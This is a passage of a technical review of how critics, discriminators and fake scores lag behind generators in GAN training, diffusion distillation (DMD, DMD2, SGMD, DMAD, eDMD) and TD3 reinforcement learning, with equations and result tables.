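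To test this, they trained a DCGAN, a widely used convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generator's images were already good. Over 4,000 updates, the gradient of the original loss fell by as much as five orders of magnitude. The gradient of the $\log D$ loss instead grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the DCGAN had already converged, and the resulting updates made the images worse. This gradient has $D$ in its denominator, and $D$ is close to zero on generated images, so small random errors in the discriminator cause large errors in the generator's update.

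The procedure is close to a refit test, but the result suggests that a critic should not always be as close as possible to its best response. With the original loss, a discriminator at its best response may give the generator no useful gradient. Researchers who used this loss therefore had to train the discriminator enough to be informative but not so much that its gradient vanished, and they had no rule for choosing the update ratio that would achieve this.

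### The Wasserstein critic and its ratio of five

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changes the loss so that a better critic is always more useful. When the original discriminator is optimal, the generator's loss is, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that equals $\log 2$ whenever they do not overlap, however close they are. The paper replaces this divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two parallel line segments a distance $|\theta|$ apart, the Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks smoothly as the segments approach, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ until they coincide.

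The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance by maximising the difference between its average output on real images and on generated ones, subject to a limit on its slope. It does not flatten out as it improves, so Arjovsky and colleagues write that "we can (and should) train the critic till optimality". They also expected this to prevent mode collapse, which comes from optimising the generator against a fixed critic, and they saw no sign of collapse in their experiments.

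The original Wasserstein GAN used five critic updates per generator update because fully optimising the critic each time took too much computation. According to *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017), the original code increased this to 100 at each of the first 25 generator steps and again after every 500 generator steps. The later bursts raise the long-run average only from 5 to about 5.2, but each works like a refit and can remove much of the critic's accumulated lag.

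Arjovsky and colleagues had two practical problems with how fast the critic could respond. They limited its slope by keeping every weight within a fixed range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. A wide range can slow the critic's approach to its optimum, because the weights can take a long time to reach the limits, while a narrow range can make gradients vanish. Training also sometimes became unstable when the critic's optimiser used momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. Those gradients were computed against earlier generators, and in the unstable runs the critic's step usually pointed against its current gradient. They switched to RMSProp, an optimiser that works better with a changing loss.

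When the critic is nearly optimal, its loss also measures the generator's progress. On photographs of bedrooms, the Wasserstein estimate fell as the images improved, whereas the corresponding estimate from a standard GAN did not. However, the true distance is the maximum over all permitted critics, so a lagging critic tends to underestimate it. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the generator is good or that the critic has fallen behind.

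### Two learning rates instead of extra updates

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the two models separate learning rates and updated the discriminator only once per generator update. To compare results, they introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which became a standard measure of image quality. It starts by passing the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and recording the activity of one of its last layers. Let $m$ and $C$ be the mean and covariance of that activity for generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ the same for real images. Then

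$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

For a single feature with means $m$ and $m_w$ and standard deviations $s$ and $s_w$, FID is $(m - m_w)^2 + (s - s_w)^2$. Lower is better. Mode collapse reduces the spread of the generated images, which raises the second term. FID does not detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged.

Their convergence theorem applies Borkar's two time-scale result to GANs and keeps most of its conditions, including a generator learning rate that shrinks faster than the discriminator's. But the resting points of the two models need only be locally stable, whereas Borkar's theorem required unique, globally stable ones. The gradients of both losses must change at a bounded rate as the parameters change, which rules out networks built from ReLUs, common units whose response has a sharp corner. The learning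 rates must shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite, and the random choice of training images must add noise with zero mean and bounded variance.

Training then converges with probability one to a stationary local Nash equilibrium, where neither model can improve its own loss by a small change. Heusel and colleagues suggest using weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to ensure that stable resting points exist. They note that with equal time scales, theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution.

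The table shows the best FID they obtained with tuned learning rates.

| Model and dataset | Discriminator's rate relative to generator's | FID, separate rates | FID, single rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA (faces) | 1/50 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1/5 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN (house numbers) | 1/10 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN (bedrooms) | 1/10 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
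| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN (bedrooms) | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator gave a better FID in every case, and on CelebA and LSUN every DCGAN run with a single rate eventually diverged. But the results are weak evidence for making the discriminator faster, because the generator had the higher learning rate in all four DCGAN experiments, by a factor of up to 50. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not measure how much one model disturbs the other, since a large generator step may barely move the discriminator's optimum. That is true, but the theorem still requires the ratio of the generator's rate to the discriminator's to tend to zero. The DCGAN results show the less surprising fact that tuning two rates works better than tuning one.

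In the WGAN-GP comparison, the single-rate baseline made five discriminator updates per generator update, while the new method made one, at three times the generator's learning rate. Multiplying the number of updates by the relative learning rate gives 5 for the baseline and 3 for the new method. By this rough measure, the new method gave the discriminator less opportunity to keep up. But if every update takes about the same time, it also made three times as many generator updates per hour, and the two methods trained for similar lengths of time. The gain may therefore have come mostly from skipping discriminator updates that the generator did not need. Diffusion distillation methods later adopted the two time-scale rule for the fake score.

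### Letting the losses set the schedule

Ouyang and Agam (2020), in *Accelerated WGAN update strategy with loss change rate balancing*, object that no fixed ratio can suit every model or every stage of training. They measure how much each model's loss has changed since the previous update, relative to its size:

$$r_d = \left|\frac{L_d^{\text{now}} - L_d^{\text{before}}}{L_d^{\text{before}}}\right|, \qquad r_g = \left|\frac{L_g^{\text{now}} - L_g^{\text{before}}}{L_g^{\text{before}}}\right|.$$

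If $r_d > \lambda r_g$, the algorithm updates the discriminator, and otherwise it updates the generator. The idea is that a model whose loss is changing quickly needs more training. The default is $\lambda = 1$, and higher values mean more generator updates.

They report that the adaptive schedule generally converges faster than a fixed ratio and often gives better images. In their simulation of a Dirac-GAN variant with a Wasserstein loss, the adaptive schedule converged but a fixed ratio of five did not. For sharpening blurred photographs and increasing image resolution, values of $\lambda$ up to 10 worked better, so on these harder tasks it helped to favour the generator over the critic.

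A change in loss is only an indirect sign of lag. The discriminator's loss can jump because of a noisy batch, and it can stay almost constant while the discriminator is far from its optimum. Dividing by the previous loss is also a problem, because a Wasserstein loss can pass through zero and make the ratio arbitrarily large. A refit test would measure lag directly, but it would take far more computation than the schedule saves.

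### GANs in 2025 and 2026

The ratio of five is still in use. *Generative modelling powered by room-temperature polariton condensates* (2026), a physics paper that trains a small GAN on handwritten digits, makes five critic updates per generator update and describes this as standard for WGAN-GP. It also sets the critic's learning rate to half the generator's, partly to keep the critic from overwhelming the generator early in training. That reason fits the original GAN loss better than the Wasserstein loss, for which *Wasserstein GAN* recommends training the critic as close to its optimum as possible.

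*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) relies on the loss function for stability. Its model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator compares each generated image with a real one instead of judging it alone. In an ordinary GAN, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. The paired comparison in effect puts a boundary near every real image, which makes the generator less likely to ignore parts of the data. R3GAN also penalizes the discriminator's gradient at real images (R1) and at generated ones (R2).

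Both penalties were necessary on the 1,000-mode digit dataset. With R1 alone, training soon diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss, and varying the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 100 did not help the relativistic version. With both penalties, the ordinary loss covered 693 modes and the relativistic loss all 1,000. R1 alone is enough for the proof of convergence near the equilibrium, but training starts far from the equilibrium. Early on, generated images look nothing like real ones, so a penalty at the real images hardly affects the discriminator's slope at the generated images, where the generator uses it, and in the failed runs that slope exploded.

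Huang and colleagues list six differences between their stripped-down starting point and DCGAN, none of which is the update ratio. They single out three whose absence often makes training fail: a loss with a convergence guarantee, a small learning rate without momentum, and no normalisation layers. On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an earlier model of the same capacity. Little of that improvement came directly from the new loss. In shorter runs, changing the loss lowered FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and modernising the networks then lowered it to 7.05. The stable loss helped mainly by letting them discard StyleGAN2's many training tricks and use newer network designs.

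## Diffusion distillation: an auxiliary score that must follow the generator

In distribution matching distillation (DMD), the fake score is a full-sized diffusion model, so every extra critic update takes a lot of compute. Much of the research since 2024 has therefore looked for ways to keep the fake score accurate with fewer updates.

### How the generator learns from two scores

Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, begin with three copies of one pretrained diffusion model. One stays frozen as the teacher, one becomes the generator and one becomes the fake score. Each round of training has five steps:

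1. The generator turns random noise $z$ into an image $x$.
2. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of a randomly chosen strength $t$, which gives $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$.
3. The teacher and the fake score each estimate the clean image behind $x_t$. Call their estimates $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{fake}}$.
4. The generator's parameters change so that $x$ moves in the direction $\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{fake}}$.
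5. The fake score takes a step on the ordinary denoising loss, $\|\mu_{\text{fake}} - x\|^2$, using the generator's images.

The fourth step follows the difference between two scores, because a denoised estimate $\mu$ corresponds to the score $-(x_t - \alpha_t\mu)/\sigma_t^2$. Subtracting one score from the other cancels $x_t$ and leaves

$$s_{\text{fake}} - s_{\text{real}} = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,(\mu_{\text{fake}} - \mu_{\text{real}}).$$

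The gradient of the generator's loss is a weighted average, over noise levels, of this difference multiplied by $dG/d\theta$, the effect of the generator's parameters on its image.

The added noise is necessary because the teacher's density is close to zero at most generated images, so its score is unreliable there. Noise blurs the teacher's and generator's distributions until they overlap.

The teacher's score pulls samples towards the nearest mode, and subtracting the fake score spreads them out. In a small demonstration by Yin and colleagues, samples that followed only the teacher's score all collapsed into the nearest mode. When the fake score was also subtracted, the samples spread across that mode, but none reached a second mode.

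DMD adds a regression loss so that the generator covers every mode. The teacher generates a set of images in advance from known noise, and the generator is trained to produce similar images from the same noise. With this loss, a one-step generator reached an image-quality score (FID) of 2.62 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. A version based on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion took 90 milliseconds per image, compared with 2,590 for the original model.

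### How an outdated fake score bends the update

Let $s^*$ be the true score of the generator's current distribution. The direction that the generator follows is

$$s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{fake}} = (s_{\text{real}} - s^*) + (s^* - s_{\text{fake}}).$$

The first bracket is the correct direction and the second is the fake score's error. As the generator approaches the teacher, the first bracket shrinks to zero, but the second shrinks only if the fake score catches up with the generator. The same lag therefore distorts the update direction more late in training.

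The same lag misdirects the update more when the generator is closer to the teacher, as a two-dimensional version of the earlier bell-curve example shows. Suppose the teacher's distribution is centred at $(0,0)$, the generator's is centred at $(1,0)$, and the fake score is still centred at $(1,1)$. If all three have the same width, the update points from the fake score's centre to the teacher's, which is 45 degrees away from the correct direction. If the generator is instead centred at $(0.1, 0)$ and the fake score at $(0.1, 1)$, the lag is the same size but the update is 84 degrees off.

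Lag can also hide a collapse. Suppose the teacher's samples have a standard deviation of 1 and the generator's have just shrunk from 1 to 0.5. An accurate fake score would push the samples apart, but one that still reflects a standard deviation of 1 matches the teacher everywhere, so the update is zero. Similarly, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* that the fake score starts training as a copy of the teacher, so the generator receives no gradient until the fake score has learned something about the generator's images.

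### DMD2: more fake-score updates instead of a regression loss

The regression loss requires a lot of computation for large models. Yin and colleagues estimate that preparing its training pairs for SDXL, a larger text-to-image model, would take about 700 days on one A100 graphics processor, more than four times the computation for the rest of their training. The loss also ties the generator to the teacher's particular way of turning noise into images, which limits the generator's quality. DMD2, the second version of their method, removes the loss.

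The table shows results on ImageNet, again at 64 by 64 pixels with a one-step generator. The critic is a discriminator in the last two rows.

| Generator's loss | Critic updates per generator update | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching and regression (original DMD) | 1 | 2.62 |
| Distribution matching | 1 | 3.48 |
| Distribution matching | 5 | 2.61 |
| Distribution matching and GAN loss (DMD2) | 5 | 1.51 |
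| GAN loss | 1 | 2.56 |
| GAN loss | 5 | 2.52 |

Without the regression loss, FID rose to 3.48 and the average brightness of the generated images swung periodically. Yin and colleagues attributed this to a fake score that could not follow the generator's changing output. Five fake-score updates per generator update stopped the swings and brought FID back to 2.61. Training also converged much faster than with the original DMD, even though the generator received fewer updates.

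The one-dimensional example in the first section produces periodic swings when the fake score learns too slowly. The remedy also suggests lag, because it changed only the number of fake-score updates, so a network that was too small or had the wrong objective would not explain the recovery. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody froze the generator and refitted the fake score to measure the tracking error.

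Ten updates were very stable but slowed training considerably. A single update with the fake score's learning rate set to five times the generator's, which is closer to the original two time-scale rule of Heusel and colleagues, worked less well than five updates. The steady-lag formula does not predict this. If one ordinary update closes a tenth of the gap, five updates leave 59% of it, whereas a single update five times as large leaves 50%. The larger step probably did worse because of noise, since it uses one batch of images while five smaller steps average over five.

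With the GAN loss alone, the extra updates made almost no difference (2.56 to 2.52), possibly because a discriminator needs to learn only how generated images differ from real ones, while the fake score has to describe the generator's whole distribution.

Adding the GAN loss to distribution matching corrects a different error, the imperfection of the teacher's score. A generator trained without real images cannot correct the teacher's mistakes, however accurate the fake score is. With the GAN loss and longer training, FID fell to 1.28. The teacher scored 2.32 with a deterministic sampler and 1.36 with a stochastic one, and needed 511 network evaluations per image.

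DMD2 also works on larger models. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yin and colleagues used ten fake-score updates per generator update and reached an FID of 8.35 on captions from the COCO image dataset, compared with 11.49 for the original DMD. For SDXL, they used five updates and a four-step generator. Earlier methods trained such generators on noisy real images, but in use every step after the first starts from the generator's own previous output, so DMD2 trains on those outputs instead. The four-step generator had an FID of 19.32, close to its teacher's 19.36, but its images were slightly less varied.

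### Brightness as a warning sign

For a new model or dataset, Yin and colleagues recommend the smallest number of fake-score updates per generator update that keeps general image statistics, such as brightness, stable. Checking these statistics requires no real images or second training run, and it can reveal a problem early enough to change the ratio.

Stable brightness, however, does not prove that the fake score is accurate. If the generator drifts steadily in one direction, the fake score can trail it by a constant distance without any swings. A generator can also lose variety while its average brightness stays the same, as in the example where the standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.5. Tracking measures of variety and, for video, motion would therefore be sensible too.

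### Adding the fake score's response to the loss

Two methods from 2024, score identity distillation and score implicit matching, change the generator's loss to account for how the fake score will respond to the generator. Both start from the Fisher divergence, half the average squared difference between the two scores. Changing the generator affects this divergence in two ways. It moves the samples to places where the scores differ by a different amount, and it changes the best-response fake score. An ordinary gradient includes only the first effect. Unrolled GANs estimate the second by simulating future critic updates, but these two methods can use a formula instead.

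Write $\Delta = \mu_{\text{fake}} - \mu_{\text{real}}$ for the disagreement between the two denoised images, and $r = x - \mu_{\text{fake}}$ for the fake score's error in reconstructing the generated image. In the notation of *SGMD*, which compares the two methods, the loss for one noisy sample is

$$\frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^4}\left(\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2 + \beta\,\Delta^{\top} r\right).$$

The first term accounts for how the samples move, and the second accounts for how the fake score changes in response. Score implicit matching fixes $\beta$ at 1, while score identity distillation leaves it adjustable.

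When the teacher and generator distributions are Gaussians of equal variance, the difference between their scores is the same at every point. Moving a sample therefore does not change the first term, so that term gives the generator no gradient. The divergence still shrinks as the generator's mean approaches the teacher's, but only because the best-response fake score changes too. The second term is needed to supply the gradient from that change.

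The formula assumes that the fake score is at its best response. If the fake score lags in this example, the update points from its outdated mean towards the teacher's mean, as DMD's update does. A method that accounts for how the critic will respond therefore still needs an up-to-date critic. *SGMD* also found that, on a large video model, score implicit matching improved tracking, but the generator often failed to converge and produced blurred results.

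### One update instead of five for video

In May 2026, *SGMD* (score gradient matching distillation) introduced a method that needs only one fake-score update per generator update. The method keeps the squared difference between the scores but blocks the gradient through the teacher's input, because training was extremely unstable with it.

It then uses the reconstruction error $r$ in both models' losses. The fake score minimises $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|^2$, the usual denoising loss multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The generator's loss includes the same quantity with a minus sign, with the $x$ inside $r$ treated as a constant, so the generator can affect $r$ only through the noisy image that the fake score receives. This pulls each generated sample towards the fake score's estimate of it, which keeps the generator from getting far ahead of what the fake score has learned.

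A simplified analysis in the paper bounds the long-run error by

$$\frac{\eta_\theta (A + \lambda B)}{\eta_\psi \lambda},$$

where $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\psi$ are the learning rates of the generator and the fake score, and $A$ and $B$ are constants that limit how fast the generator's output moves. This is the steady-lag formula in another form: movement per round divided by the fraction of the gap that one update closes. It suggests that a very small $\lambda$ allows too much lag.

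The analysis matches the experiments only loosely, because it assumes plain gradient steps, while the experiments used the AdamW optimiser. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which largely cancels a constant factor in the loss, so $\lambda$ probably acted mainly through the generator's loss.

The best value was 0.1. At 0.5, training had difficulty converging and the videos stayed blurry, probably partly because $r$ measures more than lag. Even a perfect denoiser cannot recover an image exactly from a noisy copy, and its estimate tends towards the average of the plausible images. If the generator's samples follow a bell curve, the extra term shrinks them towards their mean even when the fake score has no lag.

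The main experiment distilled Wan2.1-T2V-14B, a text-to-video model with 14 billion parameters, from 50 steps to four. It measured quality with FVD, a video version of FID where lower scores are better, and VBench, a set of automatic tests. Every method trained for 300 iterations.

| Method | Fake-score updates | FVD | Motion intensity | VBench dynamic degree | VBench quality | VBench match to prompt |
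|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 50 steps | none | 0.0 | 9.41 | 94.26 | 86.67 | 84.44 |
| DMD2 without GAN loss | 5 | 115.1 | 4.51 | 80.56 | 85.05 | 77.46 |
| Squared score difference only | 5 | 126.7 | 8.18 | 94.25 | 82.98 | 71.50 |
| Score implicit matching | 1 | 193.0 | 3.27 | 59.72 | 82.68 | 73.21 |
| SGMD | 1 | 100.3 | 9.29 | 93.06 | 84.77 | 75.64 |

SGMD had the best FVD of the distilled models and about twice the motion of DMD2, while DMD2 was slightly better in VBench quality and led by more in matching the prompt. Human raters preferred SGMD's videos overall in 65% of comparisons and DMD2's in 13%, and called the rest ties. They mostly judged the two equal in visual quality and match to the prompt. An SGMD iteration took an estimated 77.5 seconds and a DMD2 iteration 255, so training was about three times faster.

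These results do not show how much harm lag caused, because SGMD changed the generator's objective as well as the ratio. The main table has no SGMD run at five updates and no DMD2 run at one, so it is unclear whether DMD2 needed five on this task. In the third row, the squared score difference alone nearly doubled DMD2's motion with five updates, so most of the extra movement came from the new objective. SGMD's additional terms then improved FVD and quality while reducing the ratio to one, which is better evidence that they help with tracking.

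### Periodic warm-up and averaged weights

Peng and colleagues kept the ratio of five and tried two ways to make the fake score more accurate. Their main system combines distribution matching with a GAN loss and generates 256×256 ImageNet images in one step.

One method, periodic warm-up, freezes the generator and trains only the fake score for 5,000 steps in every 20,000. Each warm-up works as a partial refit, like the bursts of extra critic updates in the original Wasserstein GAN code. The other method keeps a running average of the fake score's weights and uses the averaged copy to train the generator. After 60 passes through the data, FID was 1.39 with periodic warm-up and 1.41 with averaging, close to the teacher's 1.42. The two worked less well together, so Peng and colleagues treat them as alternatives.

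Averaging the fake score's weights makes the fake score older. With the decay rate of 0.9, the averaged weights have a mean age of nine fake-score updates, or nearly two generator updates. If averaging still helps, noise in the fake score must have been doing more harm than the added delay. At five fake-score updates per generator update, lag may already have been the smaller problem.

The gains were small. In a separate test with a simpler setup, averaging improved FID from 1.60 to 1.56, and a single warm-up at the start of training improved it to 1.57. Choosing better noise levels for each loss improved it more, to 1.47. Distribution matching works poorly at very low noise, where the teacher and the fake score are almost equal and small errors in either one can exceed the difference between them.

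### Replacing the fake score with a classifier

In October 2026, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *DMAD*, proposed learning the difference between the scores directly. They train a classifier to tell the teacher's samples from the generator's after adding noise to both. The classifier's raw output, or logit, is the logarithm of the odds that a sample came from the teacher. For the best possible classifier it equals

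$$h^*(x_t) = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{generator}}(x_t),$$

which follows from the formula for the optimal discriminator. Its gradient with respect to the image is exactly $s_{\text{real}} - s^*$, the direction that DMD tries to estimate with two separate diffusion models. The generator can follow this gradient without a fake score, and the teacher can make its samples in advance. A second output of the same network compares the generator's images with real data.

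Yu and colleagues tested the idea on two Gaussian mixtures for which they could calculate the correct gradient. The classifier's normalised squared error was 0.144, compared with 1.539 for DMD's difference of scores. They held the generator's distribution fixed, so the error came from misfit, not lag. DMD is prone to misfit because, when two scores are large and similar, a small error in either can be large relative to their difference.

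With one classifier update per generator update, DMAD reached an FID of 1.24 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, and 1.04 with a different discriminator. On four-step SDXL, its FID was 14.47, compared with 19.32 for DMD2. Real data accounts for part of these results. Removing the real-data output and a weighting scheme that depends on it raised FID to 1.67 on ImageNet and 21.37 on SDXL. The ImageNet figure is still well below the 2.61 that DMD2 scored without its GAN loss, although the training schedules differed.

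Like any discriminator, the classifier still has to follow the generator. It may work with a lower ratio because its errors are smaller to begin with, or because its task changes less between updates. The experiment on fixed distributions supports the first explanation but cannot test the second.

*DMAD* also mentions FSF-DMD, a 2026 method that drops the separate fake-score network and derives a substitute from the generator itself.

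### When a perfectly fitted fake score is still wrong

When a generator takes several steps, its fake score can give the wrong update even if it doesn't lag. In *eDMD*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) traced this error to the images the fake score trains on. The generator predicts a clean image at each of its four steps, but users see only the last one. DMD2 trains the fake score on predictions from all the steps, so the score learns a mixture of intermediate and final images.

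Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution, $q$ the distribution of the generator's final images and $\nu$ the distribution on which the fake score trains. Let $D_p$, $D_q$ and $D_\nu$ be the denoised estimates of models that fit each distribution perfectly, and let $A$ be the teacher's estimate as training uses it. The generator's update is then

$$A - D_\nu = (A - D_p) + (D_p - D_q) + (D_q - D_\nu).$$

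The first bracket comes from guidance, a common technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt, and is zero without it. The second is the correct update, which is zero when the final images match the teacher's. The third is zero only if the fake score trains on the same distribution as the final images. Otherwise, it can keep pushing the generator away from a correct result.

Suppose, for example, that all four steps contribute equally to the fake score's training data. The final images have the right average brightness, but the predictions from the first three steps are one unit too dark. The fake score then learns a distribution that is 0.75 units too dark on average, so the update tends to brighten final images that were already correct. If the earlier predictions don't change, the update can reach zero only when the final images are three units too bright, because only then is the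 average over all four steps correct. Zhao and colleagues prove that, without guidance, when the update is zero, the final images' error in any average quantity is minus three times the mean error of the earlier steps.

This is misfit because the fake score is optimal for its training objective, but that objective targets the wrong distribution. A refit test would show no lag, and more updates would only bring the score closer to that distribution. This misfit does not explain DMD2's trouble on ImageNet, because a one-step generator has no intermediate predictions.

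As a remedy, *eDMD* trains the fake score only on final images and uses it to correct every step. In a two-dimensional test, this left a generator unchanged when its final samples were already correct. Training the fake score on all the steps, or on intermediate states in the style of TDM, another distillation method, pushed the same generator away from the teacher.

The effect also appears in large image models. Zhao and colleagues measured image quality with HPSv3++, a learned model of human preferences. When they trained the fake score on intermediate states instead of final images, the best HPSv3++ score fell from 11.17 to 10.12 for a generator distilled from SD3-Medium, and from 12.70 to 11.10 for one distilled from FLUX.2-klein-4B. Repeated runs of the same setup varied by about 0.1. They also took a trained FLUX generator and switched the fake score's training to predictions from all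 the steps, leaving everything else unchanged. Image quality declined, and the earlier predictions moved closer to the final images.

The fake score still has to keep up with the generator when training uses final images, because those images change as the generator learns. *eDMD* uses five fake-score updates per generator update, the same ratio as DMD2.

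## Robot control with TD3: delaying the policy until the critic catches up

A fake score trains on the generator's images, which are direct examples of what it has to describe, whereas a critic in robot control trains partly on its own earlier predictions. An error in one prediction can therefore spread to others, and the policy's updates tend to make it worse. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proposed TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) to control these errors in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. One of TD3's three changes is to update the policy half as often as the critic, and they tested how much this delay contributes.

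### A critic that trains on its own predictions

A simulated robot's state $s$ describes the positions and speeds of its joints. The policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a = \pi(s)$, such as the forces to apply, and the simulator returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The critic, a Q-function $Q(s,a)$, predicts the total reward the robot will receive if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value.

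Observing the whole total would take many steps, so the critic trains towards a bootstrapped target, which combines one observed reward with a prediction of the rest:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

TD3 builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which stores past steps in a replay buffer, samples random batches from it, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$ on each batch. DDPG then uses the critic's gradient, $\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, to shift the policy's actions in the direction that increases $Q(s,a)$.

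The critic never matches every target exactly, and its errors add up. Fujimoto and colleagues show that its output is the expected discounted sum of $r_i - \delta_i$ instead of $r_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward and $\delta_i$ is the error left at step $i$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant error of 0.1 per step shifts the prediction by 10.

### How the policy turns random errors into overestimates

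The policy's updates favour actions with high predictions, whether the actions are good or the critic overrates them. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. If the critic's training target uses that highest prediction, the overestimate spreads to the preceding state.

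DDPG's policy takes small steps up a slope and doesn't jump to the highest prediction, so it is less obvious that it would cause overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it does by comparing two small policy updates of equal length. One follows the critic's slope and produces $\pi_{\text{critic}}$, and the other follows the slope of the true value and produces $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Write $\hat{Q}$ for the critic's average prediction for a policy's actions and $Q$ for their true average value. If the critic does not underestimate $\pi_{\text{true}}$, then

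$$\hat{Q}(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \ge \hat{Q}(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge Q(\pi_{\text{critic}}).$$

The first inequality holds because following the critic's slope raises the critic's prediction the most, and the last holds because following the true slope raises the true value the most. The critic therefore overestimates the policy its own slope produces, or at best estimates it correctly.

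Part of this overestimation comes from lag. When the policy moves to an overrated action, the critic can correct its prediction only after the robot has tried the action and training has used the result. The rest comes from fitting the critic to limited data. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, derives a bound that involves both. The overestimation in a single target can grow with the square of the critic's uncertainty and with how fully the policy exploits the current critic at each round. A higher policy learning rate increases this exploitation.

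Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation in DDPG on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They averaged the critic's predictions over 10,000 states and compared the average with the discounted reward that the current policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were clearly too high on both robots. This comparison measures the critic's error for the current policy, but it doesn't show how much of that error comes from lag and how much from misfit.

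### Hopper with a fixed policy and a learning one

DDPG steadies the bootstrapped target by computing it with a target network, a copy of the critic whose parameters $\omega'$ slowly follow the critic's own parameters $\omega$:

$$\omega' \leftarrow \tau\omega + (1-\tau)\omega'.$$

With $\tau = 1$ the copy is identical to the critic, so there is in effect no target network.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on Hopper with $\tau$ set to 1, 0.1 and 0.01. When they kept the policy fixed, all three settings converged to similar values, although $\tau = 1$ made the estimates more volatile. When the policy also learned from the critic, the fast-updating targets led to highly divergent values.

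The critic learned stably without a target network when the policy was frozen, as in a refit test, so the divergence required a changing policy. A feedback loop fits the results better than lag alone. The policy moves towards overrated actions, the target then includes the critic's predictions for those actions, and the predictions rise further before real rewards can correct them. Lag alone does not explain the divergence, because a slower target network makes the critic follow the policy more slowly, and the slower setting was the stable one.

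### Three remedies

TD3 replaces the ordinary target with

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\omega'_i}\big(s', \pi'(s') + \epsilon\big),$$

where $\pi'$ is a slowly changing copy of the policy. The formula contains two of the three remedies:

- **Paired critics.** TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions. This can cause underestimation, but the policy tends to avoid underrated actions, so those errors spread less.
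- **Smoothed targets.** A little random noise $\epsilon$, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit of 0.5 in either direction, keeps a narrow peak in the critic's output from setting the target.

The third remedy is to update the policy and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, so that the critics can become more accurate before the policy learns from them. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce errors further, but it would have left the policy with too few updates because they trained the critics only once per simulator step.

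A delay of two, meaning one policy update for every two critic updates, slows the policy only modestly relative to the critic. Fujimoto and colleagues compared TD3 with OpenAI's implementation of DDPG, in which the critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's. For TD3, they raised the policy's rate to match the critic's and then halved the number of policy updates. By this rough measure, TD3's critic has less of a speed advantage over its policy than the critic in the older implementation.

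### What the delay contributes

The table shows the average reward near the end of training, across ten runs of a million steps each. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner and Ant has four legs. The re-tuned DDPG uses TD3's network design and settings but none of its three remedies.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
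| TD3 without smoothed targets | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without paired critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Re-tuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Re-tuned DDPG with the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |

The delay clearly helped only on Hopper, where it raised TD3's score by 37%. It made almost no difference on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Ant it raised the score by 11%, but TD3's results there had a standard deviation of about 1,000 across runs in the main comparison, so the 431-point gain could easily be chance. When Fujimoto and colleagues added the delay to the re-tuned DDPG, the score rose by 38% on Hopper but fell by 10% on HalfCheetah. The paired critics mattered much more to TD3, whose score fell by 44% on Hopper and Walker2d and by 80% on Ant without them.

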